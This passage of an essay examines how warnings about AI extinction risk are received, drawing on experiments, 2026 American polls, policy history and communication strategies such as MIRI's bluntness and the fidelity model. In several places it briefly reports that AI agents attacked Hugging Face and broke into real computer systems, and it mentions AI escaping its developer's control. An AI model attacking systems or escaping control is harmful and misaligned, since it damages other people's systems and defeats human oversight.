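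The article on risks did have one negative effect in the experiment. Its readers became less confident that science solves problems rather than creating new ones. The change was small (0.22 points), but scientists who issue warnings presumably want the public to trust science.

None of these results suggests that frightening messages make people laugh at the danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, even recommends that communicators who want to highlight AI's risks use vivid stories, particularly ones that put a human face on those risks. However, the experiments measured people's views of AI, not their views of those who warn about it. A participant could become warier of AI and still think the person predicting extinction is a crank.

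### Extinction and present harms

Many critics instead complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, faked pornography and misinformation. If so, the warning turns people who also want stricter rules for AI into opponents.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed between groups in subject but not in tone.

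People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their worries about immediate harms mostly did not change, though in the first study they also thought AI slightly more capable of causing those harms.

One result supports the critics' view. In the second study, readers of the extinction headlines thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and that many tests will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest study.

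The headlines made extinction more believable without making it people's main worry. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading such headlines every week for years could have a different effect, and a tabloid headline might have a worse effect than one in the style of the New York Times.

Even if voters can worry about two dangers at once, a ministry has to decide how to use its staff. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether extinction should be the most important risk, a dispute that an opinion survey can't settle. It argues that rich countries favour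 this framing and neglect people in poorer ones, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of a harm that had already happened before today's chatbots.

### Last place in a message test

People can believe in a danger and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey, carried out on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

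Jobs did best on average, children also did well, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people want to act. The result is good evidence that extinction is a weaker appeal than jobs, but it is no evidence that extinction puts people off.

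Each theme's score also depended on only three messages. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Participants picked the theme's other messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored differently.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for extinction's low rank: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate compounding growth, and respond more to dangers they can imagine happening to them. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested any of these for AI. Their results count somewhat against the first, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind and did moderately well.

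The researchers also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. News in August 2025 about teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots produced far more searches, and interest in "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The researchers note that searches are a crude measure of concern because they jump with the news.

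In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack that may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

### Dire warnings about the climate

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer suggested why a frightening message might reduce belief in climate change. They proposed that many people need to think of the world as fair and orderly, and that when news of a ruined climate threatens this belief, they protect it by doubting that the climate is changing. In one of the two experiments they reported in support, 45 people from 15 American cities did a task that they thought was about unscrambling sentences, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings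 boost skepticism*.

*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) found that dire messages that presented the problem as unsolvable made people more sceptical, while dire messages that presented it as solvable made them less sceptical. This was true only of people with a strong belief in a just world, so the finding was narrower than the slogan that fear backfires.

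If the same thing happened with AI, it would be the best available evidence that the simplified version is less credible. Retellings often leave out the remedy, which makes the danger sound unsolvable.

But an experiment with 45 people can easily produce a result by chance. Willer and colleagues themselves called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed new ones with 6,860 people. A larger project, whose team included both Feinberg and Willer, gives further reason for caution about influential findings in this field. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated studies of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans.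 Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

If experts who choose their words carefully can shift opinion by only a few points, one clumsy headline probably can't do much damage. Hundreds of such headlines over several years might, but nobody has tested that.

### The American polls of autumn 2026

Several organisations polled Americans soon after Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC released a poll in October, and the Los Angeles Times reported its main findings in *Most Americans say AI is developing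 too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue for the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
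| Quinnipiac University Poll | What should AI companies do about the pace of development? (four options) | Stop until someone can evaluate safety 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Most Americans evidently don't find the danger laughable. The 17 per cent who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" went much further than Hubinger, who put the chance above 10 per cent. Some may have chosen the strongest answer just to express unease. But if these people had heard a crude version of the warning, they apparently believed it, and it may have alarmed them more than the careful version would have.

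How much the figures show depends on the wording of the questions. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and somebody who puts the chance at 1 in 100 could reasonably be somewhat concerned. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and nearly half chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which was the most popular, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban therefore had much less support than his general concern.

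Supporters of both parties were worried about AI, Democrats more so. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was wider on policy, with 58 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of Trump voters favouring a pause. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Critch and Krueger had feared that opinion on AI would split along party lines. There are signs of this, but neither party had adopted the issue as its own, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

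The Politico figures can't show whether Trump persuaded his voters that the danger was a hoax, because he posted the claim on the second day of Public First's three-day poll. The later polls can't show this either without an earlier poll that asked the same groups the same question.

#### Earlier readings

Pollsters rarely repeat a question about extinction word for word. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60 per cent of people in both years were concerned about losing control of AI. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is not clear evidence of an increase, because its question was about human survival and the earlier surveys also covered other countries.

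Quinnipiac did repeat a milder question. In late September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the end of March. Between the two polls, AI agents broke into real systems, Coxon resigned, and the president called the warnings a hoax. Either these events hardly affected people's answers, or they pushed opinion in opposite directions.

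That second possibility makes it hard to infer causes from polls. Suppose mockery of AI warnings lowered concern by 5 percentage points and the attack on Hugging Face raised it by 10. A poll would show a rise of 5, and the mockery would look harmless. The chief executives of leading AI companies also asked for a slower pace that month, which could have raised concern without anyone reading Coxon's post. High concern after a crude warning shows that the warning did not destroy the public's belief in the danger, but it doesn't show that a careful warning would have done worse.

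Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was of self-driving lorries running day and night on the interstate. He then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The film didn't seem to make the subject silly to him. But he also said he could do nothing to control what happened, which is a natural conclusion for someone who has heard about the danger but not about any remedy.

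His answer also shows how hard it is to test whether people judge a cause by the version of its warning that reaches them. Theusch had a film in mind, but a machine might also take his job, and either could have influenced his answer.

### Trust in the people who warn

About half of the Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 per cent thought such statements were marketing. The suspicion that companies frighten people to sell products is common but not the majority view.

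Two weeks later, however, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, because someone may believe that a chief executive is truly afraid of his product and still distrust him for building it.

If blunt warnings contributed to the public's distrust of AI companies, that distrust may have helped the cause. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and people who trusted the companies would have less reason to want outside checks. But distrust could hurt the cause if the public stopped listening to companies that disclose real problems.

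Neither poll asked about the academics and campaigners who warn about AI. In an announcement about a June 2025 paper, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that Americans saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, though their views of AI scientists were less political. This doesn't show that exaggerated warnings were to blame, because people may instead dislike what AI scientists make. If so, they might trust a scientist more for criticising it.

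### Policy language from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 senior officials took a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI seriously, although it did not explain how AI might cause extinction or propose a detailed remedy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the warning, a statement by the Center for AI Safety, in her annual speech to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that people were also discussing existential risk from AI in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November.

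Others resisted, including the editors of Nature, who wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In early 2024 a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, though it accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. These critics disputed how important the claim was, which they could do without misquoting it.

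The main fight of 2024 was over California's Senate Bill 1047. It would have required companies to write and follow safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. Some opponents dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

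Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, explaining that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year later he signed a weaker law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

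In February 2025 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He argued that too many rules could kill a growing industry, and that large companies might ask for safety regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but kept its focus on catastrophic risks. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Later that year the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Critics who think that extreme risks crowd out present ones could cite the institute's narrower remit, although the government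 may have had other reasons to avoid an argument about free speech.

### Other reasons for the change

There are simpler explanations for Vance's speech than the idea that crude warnings had discredited the subject. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance spoke. Republicans had promised to do so during the 2024 campaign, and few voters are likely to have chosen a president because of the tone of AI warnings. A new government that dislikes regulation could be expected to give such a speech even if nobody had made crude warnings about AI.

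Lobbying is another explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the Californian bill, which would have cost them money and exposed them to lawsuits. A company in that position will call the danger science fiction if the phrase works, or find another argument if it doesn't. Trippenbach and colleagues add that organised interests have more influence over policy when the public ranks an issue low, as it did with AI. They worried about new political funds created to elect opponents of AI regulation.

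Britain dropped the familiar dangers first and kept the strange-sounding ones, the opposite of what we would expect if ridicule had been the main cause. California rejected a strict bill on catastrophic risk and accepted a mild one on the same subject, so the burden on companies seems to have mattered more than how plausible the danger sounded. The Trump administration wanted fewer rules of every kind. The "science fiction" label may still have lost the strict bill a few supporters, or given wavering politicians a respectable reason to oppose it.

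By September 2026 extinction was again a subject of national politics, after a warning much cruder than the official language of 2023. The Associated Press described the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. The Express Tribune reported that Republicans and Democrats in Washington were debating how to combine safeguards with competition against China. This return is some evidence that crude language does not do lasting damage to a subject's standing. But AI agents had by then broken into real computers, and such incidents may restore a warning's credibility however badly it was worded.

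Trump is the clearest example of a senior official who used a caricature of the warning to reject it. He had opposed restrictions on AI long before he wrote about marching robots, so the caricature probably helped him defend his policy rather than caused it. There is also little sign that the warning has lost standing among experts, since more than half of the AI researchers participating in the recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Nobody has measured how many officials privately avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish.

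### Apocalyptic wording and violence

After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, critics accused people who warn about extinction of encouraging violence. Abrams (2026) makes this case in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, while still wanting AI companies to be open about risks. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and are more willing to support extreme acts. In one example of apocalyptic wording, someone in the trailer for a documentary about AI claims to know AI risk workers who "don't expect their children to make it to high school".

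The suspect was probably motivated in part by a belief about extinction. Before the attack, he told the makers of a podcast that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". According to Abrams, he also had a manifesto that described humanity's approaching destruction and listed AI executives to kill.

It is much less clear that the wording of warnings was to blame. The careful version also includes the claim that AI may kill everyone, and someone who had read only careful papers could have reached the same conclusion about Altman. The suspect's statement contained the hedge "likely". PauseAI members had told him that they did not use violence, so he had a peaceful alternative.

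Simplification could still contribute, because someone who hears that AI will kill us all, and hears nothing about treaties, safety research or new laws, may decide that ordinary politics is useless. This is plausible, but Abrams offers no data on it and argues mainly from comparisons. The Islamic State used visions of the end of the world to justify its brutality, and some white supremacists hope to hasten society's collapse. But those movements praised killing, whereas the main groups that warn about AI condemn it. Ted Kaczynski, another of Abrams's examples, began sending bombs in 1978 because he hated industrial society as a whole.

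Very few people who expect a catastrophe become violent. In a 2022 poll that Abrams cites, nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. In a Politico poll, 17 per cent said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, which would amount to roughly 45 million adults. Besides the attack on Altman's house, Abrams names one recent case linked to fear of AI, that of the Zizians, a small cult-like group connected with six deaths.

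Even a tiny rate of violence can matter when a belief is widespread. If one in ten million believers turned violent, 45 million believers would include four or five attackers, and 90 million would include about nine. On that reasoning, any successful campaign about a deadly danger slightly raises the risk of violence, even if all its messages are sober, and raises it more if it names the people responsible.

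The attack could also have reduced support for the cause. Five months later, nearly half of Americans favoured a pause in AI development. Nobody had asked them the same question just before the attack, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

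## Caution, bluntness and silence: what communicators should do

Any wording of a public warning carries some risk, and staying silent has downsides too, so the advice to communicators is modest: weigh the risk of distortion before speaking. People who accept this still disagree about what to do next. Some would use only channels that preserve detail, even if they reach few people. Others would state the frightening conclusion as plainly as they can, or begin with harms the public can already see.

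### The fidelity model

The best-known case for caution comes from the effective altruism movement. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, ranked ways of spreading an idea by how much of its content and nuance survives. The ranking depends on four things:

- **Breadth:** how many ideas the speaker can explain.
- **Depth:** how much detail the speaker can give about each.
- **Environment:** whether the setting encourages people to change their minds.
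- **Feedback:** whether the speaker can notice misunderstandings and adjust.

A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well. Even perfect copying can't restore nuance that the original message left out. If the sender had to squeeze a complicated idea into a two-sentence email, the nuance is still missing when a thousand people forward it word for word.

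Vaughan also feared that publicity could leave fewer people open to an idea. People may hear of an idea without coming to like it, and someone who first meets it in a silly form may ignore a better account later. A burst of coverage could therefore win some supporters now but reduce the total number who might ever join.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which published Vaughan's post and runs conferences for the movement, had already shifted its effort from the mass media towards books, podcasts, academic work and meetings in person, though it did not rule out the mass media. Its *Models of Community Building* also encourages people to think about how to keep nuance on whatever platform they use.

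Aird recommended the fidelity model in his 2020 post for Convergence Analysis and added a rule of thumb that careful thought is usually worthwhile if an idea could have a large effect and is not yet well known. After thinking it through, a communicator might share the idea anyway, change the framing or the audience, or keep quiet. Aird acknowledged that some people may already be too cautious. By his rule, the claim that AI could kill everyone needed more thought in 2003 than it does today, when most people have heard some version of it.

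He also pointed readers to Schubert's advice on hedge drift. An obvious precaution for scientists is to give a paper a title that is accurate without the rest of the paper. But such titles tend to be long and dull, so a scientist who uses one gives up attention for everyone else's benefit. If only the most conscientious scientists do it, journalists may write about other scientists' papers instead. Campaigners have the same problem, since one group's restraint leaves more room for louder groups.

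### What silence costs

Five years after Vaughan's post, Arepo complained in *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022) that the movement had adopted the policy based on a few anecdotes. Arepo thought it unclear whether a few people doing almost exactly what you want are worth more than many people doing something a bit like it. For example, Peter Singer's arguments for animal welfare helped inspire an animal rights movement with a different philosophy. Many people also now eat less meat without giving it up, a diluted form of what he advocated. Arepo believed both changes had been very good for animals.

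The complaint is a little unfair to CEA, which had some experience behind its policy. In a comment on .impact's *impact updates 3 of 3*, someone who evidently worked at CEA said it had "consistently failed to see much of a return" from mass media. That is a reason to spend the time on something else, but it doesn't show that the coverage did harm.

Avoiding journalists can also make coverage worse. Arepo invited a reporter from the Economist to a hotel in Blackpool where effective altruists lived and worked, then withdrew the invitation on a friend's advice. The reporter came anyway, and Arepo's group turned him away at the door. The reporter wrote that none of the residents was keen to talk, and included a neighbouring hotelier's complaints about the noise.

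A commenter called Habryka defended the old habit of avoiding interviews. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community regretted it, because the journalists had twisted their words and given them no chance to object. Another commenter half-remembered a survey in which about 20 per cent of people involved in news events thought the reports were seriously wrong, while 60 per cent found only minor errors. A third pointed out that a bad article after an interview doesn't show that refusing would have produced a better one. He suggested, mostly as a joke, that people toss a coin to decide whether to accept each request, then compare the results.

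If a group keeps quiet, its supporters and opponents will describe it, as well as journalists. Supporters repeat its arguments from memory and opponents repeat the worst of them, so newcomers may form an opinion before they hear from the group itself. An official social media account can't explain much in a short post, but it can correct errors where people see them. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, argue that institutions slow to engage online have repeatedly lost ground to people with weaker facts and better tactics. They cite a survey in which 38 per cent of Americans said they checked the news regularly in 2022, down from 51 per cent in 2016. The rest mostly come across public issues while looking for entertainment.

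Their account also suggests that a message can reach a large audience without losing fidelity. Some popular podcasts last up to three hours, long enough to explain a probability and a remedy. But hosts expect guests to chat about many things, and experts have trained themselves to stay on message. DiResta and Kleinfeld add that many Americans now find polished statements from institutions overly cautious or manipulative, and see a messy, spontaneous manner as a sign of honesty. If this is right, speakers can lose credibility by sounding too careful.

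### The case for bluntness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group led by Nate Soares, chose to be blunt after considering the alternatives. The goal of its 2024 communications strategy, written by Gretta Duleba, was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to protect the group's credibility by not seeming weird.

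Duleba disagreed, mainly because she thought a mild message can't produce support for a drastic measure. A senator who has heard only that AI needs better oversight will not vote to close the world's most advanced AI projects. Duleba also thought another moderate voice would add little, because other organisations were already making the moderate case. Many of their staff, she wrote, agreed with MIRI in private but put out a "watered-down version" in public. She believed, too, that audiences could tell when someone was managing them.

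That last reason applies only to people who want something drastic. A campaigner who wants companies to report accidents doesn't need to convince anyone that humanity is about to die, and may lose votes by trying. Duleba accepted that politicians might discount MIRI or stop inviting it for a while. She also made a smaller request, that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch" so they could halt dangerous development if they later chose to.

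In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that caution makes people doubt the speaker's sincerity. Listeners notice embarrassment, and they learn to treat extinction as shameful from a person who mentions it that way. A small request can also make the speaker seem insincere. Soares had advised the drafters of California's Senate Bill 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. He describes the resulting bill as more or less asking companies for annual safety reports, and thinks politicians reasonably wondered why anyone who feared that everyone would die would ask for paperwork.

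One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits the episode supports either view. Governor Newsom's stated reason for the veto is little help in deciding between them.

Soares's better evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Yudkowsky sent to prominent people before publication. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

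The endorsements show that some influential people will take a blunt argument seriously after reading a book-length defence of it. But a book has plenty of breadth and depth, so Vaughan would expect it to do fairly well, and the endorsements are weak evidence of how people would receive a blunt headline. The drafter of the California bill was impressed by them, but noted that courage working in 2025 doesn't show it would have worked in 2023.

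Soares's advice also allows hedging. By cowardice he means hiding what you believe, and he accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction can say so firmly, but Soares would object if they met a minister and talked only about spam.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, cautious and blunt communicators both say what they honestly think, and each camp also happens to believe that its own message is better public relations.

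### A sentence and a title

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its 2023 statement on extinction short. According to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who disagreed about specifics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta.

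The statement's wording also survived because it was only 22 words long, so journalists had no reason to shorten it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed all of it. So did Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023), which added the comment "Yikes". That article's introduction was dramatic, but its readers could still see the original and judge it for themselves.

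The center was less careful with its own summary. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the phrase "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which suggests that the two risks are equally large. The signatories had asked governments to make the risk from AI a priority alongside nuclear war, which people could support even if they thought extinction from AI much less likely. As with the British universities' health research, some of the exaggeration began in the press office.

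A statement that gives no reasons also encourages people to ask about motives. The Los Angeles Times headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) went on to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* asked much the same thing. Explaining the danger might have helped answer that question, but more hedges wouldn't have.

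The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is shorter still, but it keeps its condition. It also implies a remedy, that nobody should build it, but it leaves out doubt. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, by thezvi, quotes Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the launch, as calling the title "pretty intense" and saying that it conveys a lot of confidence. Euan Lawson, who edits a British medical journal, wrote that he almost blushed to repeat the book's message because it seemed so "melodramatic".

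*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, but reviews were mixed. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Collier's *More Was Possible* found it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", and Transformer's *Book Review* thought it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. A gentler title would not have made the book more coherent or less of a chore. Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but warned that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

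These reactions fit the premise that some people find the blunt form of a warning less credible, since the message itself embarrassed Lawson. They don't show that the title reduced support for the cause overall, because nobody sold the same book under a milder title, and it might have sold far fewer copies that way.

### Starting with harms people can see

Other communicators prefer to begin with fraud, lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, and mention extinction later or not at all. The public can check that these harms happen, and messages about jobs did best in the American test in which extinction ranked last. Starting with these harms also avoids asking a stranger to accept several unfamiliar ideas at once.

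The approach has drawbacks if the speaker's main worry is extinction. A law against faked pornography may be good, but it won't stop a company from losing control of a superintelligence. People who join a campaign about jobs may also feel cheated when they learn what its leaders care about most. MacAskill faced a mild version of this problem. His first book, *Doing Good Better*, played down his and his colleagues' concern for the distant future. He said in 2022 that the book differed significantly from the most accurate account he could have given of their thinking, partly because of the publisher's demands.

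Soares thinks communicators who use small examples can also underestimate their listeners. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. The guests had evidently misjudged this official, though one official isn't representative.

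Communicators can warn about both extinction and immediate harms. In the press release for the 2023 statement, Hendrycks called for action on misinformation and malicious use as well as extinction. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people much less worried about immediate harms.

The choice of example matters more if the speaker wants to end with extinction. Job losses show that AI is powerful, but not that anyone could lose control of it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is both a present harm and a small example of the problem that worries MIRI. In 2024, Duleba's team doubted that anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities before it was too late, although it supported other people's work on milder examples. A speaker can now start with what the agents did in the attack, then explain why more capable ones might be harder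 to stop. Listeners who reject that explanation will still have learned about a real attack.

### Reach against accuracy

An example with invented figures shows what the cautious and the blunt disagree about. A careful channel, such as a long lecture series, reaches 10,000 people, and 90 per cent of them understand the message accurately. A mass channel reaches 1,000,000, but only 30 per cent do.

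Count the benefit of one accurately informed person as 1, and the cost of one misled person as *c*. Then:

careful channel = 9,000 − 1,000*c*

mass channel = 300,000 − 700,000*c*

The mass channel does better if 300,000 − 700,000*c* is greater than 9,000 − 1,000*c*, or when *c* is less than 291,000/699,000 (about 0.42). So the mass channel is the better choice if each misled person does less than about 42 per cent as much harm as each informed person does good.

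| Change to the example | Mass channel does better if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.42 |
| Mass channel reaches 10 million | 0.43 |
| Mass channel reaches 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 10% of the mass audience understands | 0.10 |
| 50% of the mass audience understands | 0.98 |
| Each person on the careful channel matters 10 times as much | 0.30 |
| Each person on the careful channel matters 30 times as much | 0.04 |
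| Half of those misled by the mass channel would have heard a crude version anyway | 0.83 |

Making a large audience ten times larger hardly changes the answer, because the numbers of misled and informed people grow in proportion. How accurately the audience understands the message matters far more, so a campaigner who can raise understanding from 30 to 50 per cent should do that before looking for more viewers.

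Which channel is better also depends on who is listening. If the careful channel reaches ministers and their advisers, each of them may matter much more than a random viewer. If each matters more than about 33 times as much, the careful channel is better even if misleading people does no harm. Skluug and the commenters on *Terminator* had the same disagreement about audiences.

The last row of the table shows how considering silence changes the result. Even if you say nothing, some people will hear a caricature of the idea anyway, so they are no worse off hearing one from a report of your speech. This hardly applies to an idea nobody has heard of, but by September 2026 many Americans had already heard that AI might kill them.

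*c* is the hardest number to estimate. Vaughan later accepted that some misunderstandings do little damage, and was happy for people to widely spread the idea of giving to effective charities. For AI, the experiments and polls suggest that a crude warning usually leaves people somewhat more worried, which may help the cause. That would make *c* small or negative for an average member of the public. It could still be large for an official who sees one silly headline and decides never to read about the subject again.

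The example also treats the two channels as alternatives. An organisation that can use both need only ask whether the mass channel does more good than harm by itself, which it does here if *c* is below 3/7, or about 0.43. MIRI planned to combine them, using interviews and social media to attract people, and books and a detailed online reference to supply what the short versions left out. This plan works only if enough people go on to read the longer material.

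### Wording a warning

Several easy techniques might improve accuracy on any channel. The complaints about Jacob Coxon's resignation thread are a useful test of them. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and shared no emails or screenshots showing that a company had ignored warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

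#### Words that survive being cut

People will quote the most striking sentence on its own, so it should include the most important condition. Coxon put the danger in one post and the idea of coordination in another, and the public repeated the danger. If he thought it was their view, he could have added five words and written that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade unless companies slow down together.

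An editor can easily delete a condition at the end of a sentence, but it is harder to delete one that the rest of the sentence depends on. The title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", for example, would work poorly without its first half. The evidence for writing warnings this way is modest. Newspapers printed the 22-word statement in full, and journalists in the British study of health news didn't avoid press releases with caveats, but nobody seems to have tested different placements of a condition in an AI warning.

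#### A remedy the audience can use

Coxon's thread proposed remedies, but none that ordinary readers could carry out. A friend of Forlini's who covers the arts for a local news outlet asked what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". The suggestion to call legislators came from other people on social media. Coxon could have made it himself and named the measure he wanted.

The climate experiments that found an advantage in presenting problems as solvable rather than hopeless are too weak to prove that a remedy makes a danger more believable. Including a remedy is still useful, because frightened people can't help if they are given nothing to do. But the remedy needs as much care as the warning. Yudkowsky described his in detail, and critics have quoted its mention of an airstrike ever since.

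Forlini also saw an advantage in Coxon's vagueness. Other researchers may find it easier to say they are uneasy if nobody expects them to produce documents. Detailed evidence would have made a stronger case, but Coxon could offer a remedy without leaking anything.

#### A probability with a definition

To be useful, a probability needs a stated event, period and set of assumptions. Hubinger gave an event and a period, but he didn't say whether his "above 10 per cent" assumed that companies would continue at their present pace. A fuller version might be: "If companies go on as they are, I think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone by 2036. This is my judgement, and nobody can calculate it."

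Probabilities helped participants make better decisions in the road-salt experiment, though the participants could see each morning whether the roads had frozen. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, a philosophical paper on public science, supports hedging when a flat claim would depend on standards that the audience may not share, which is another reason to give the number separately from the conclusion. "AI is too dangerous to build" combines an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger is acceptable. Someone who hears only the estimate can decide for themselves how much is acceptable.

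#### Rehearsing the hostile summary

Before publishing, a writer can draft the nastiest one-sentence summary that an opponent could support with a quotation. If the summary is false, a few extra words may prevent it. Yudkowsky could have avoided some of the confusion about nuclear weapons in 2023 by writing "conventional airstrike". If the summary is true, like "he wants governments to be ready to bomb data centres", the writer has to decide whether the point is worth making despite the criticism.

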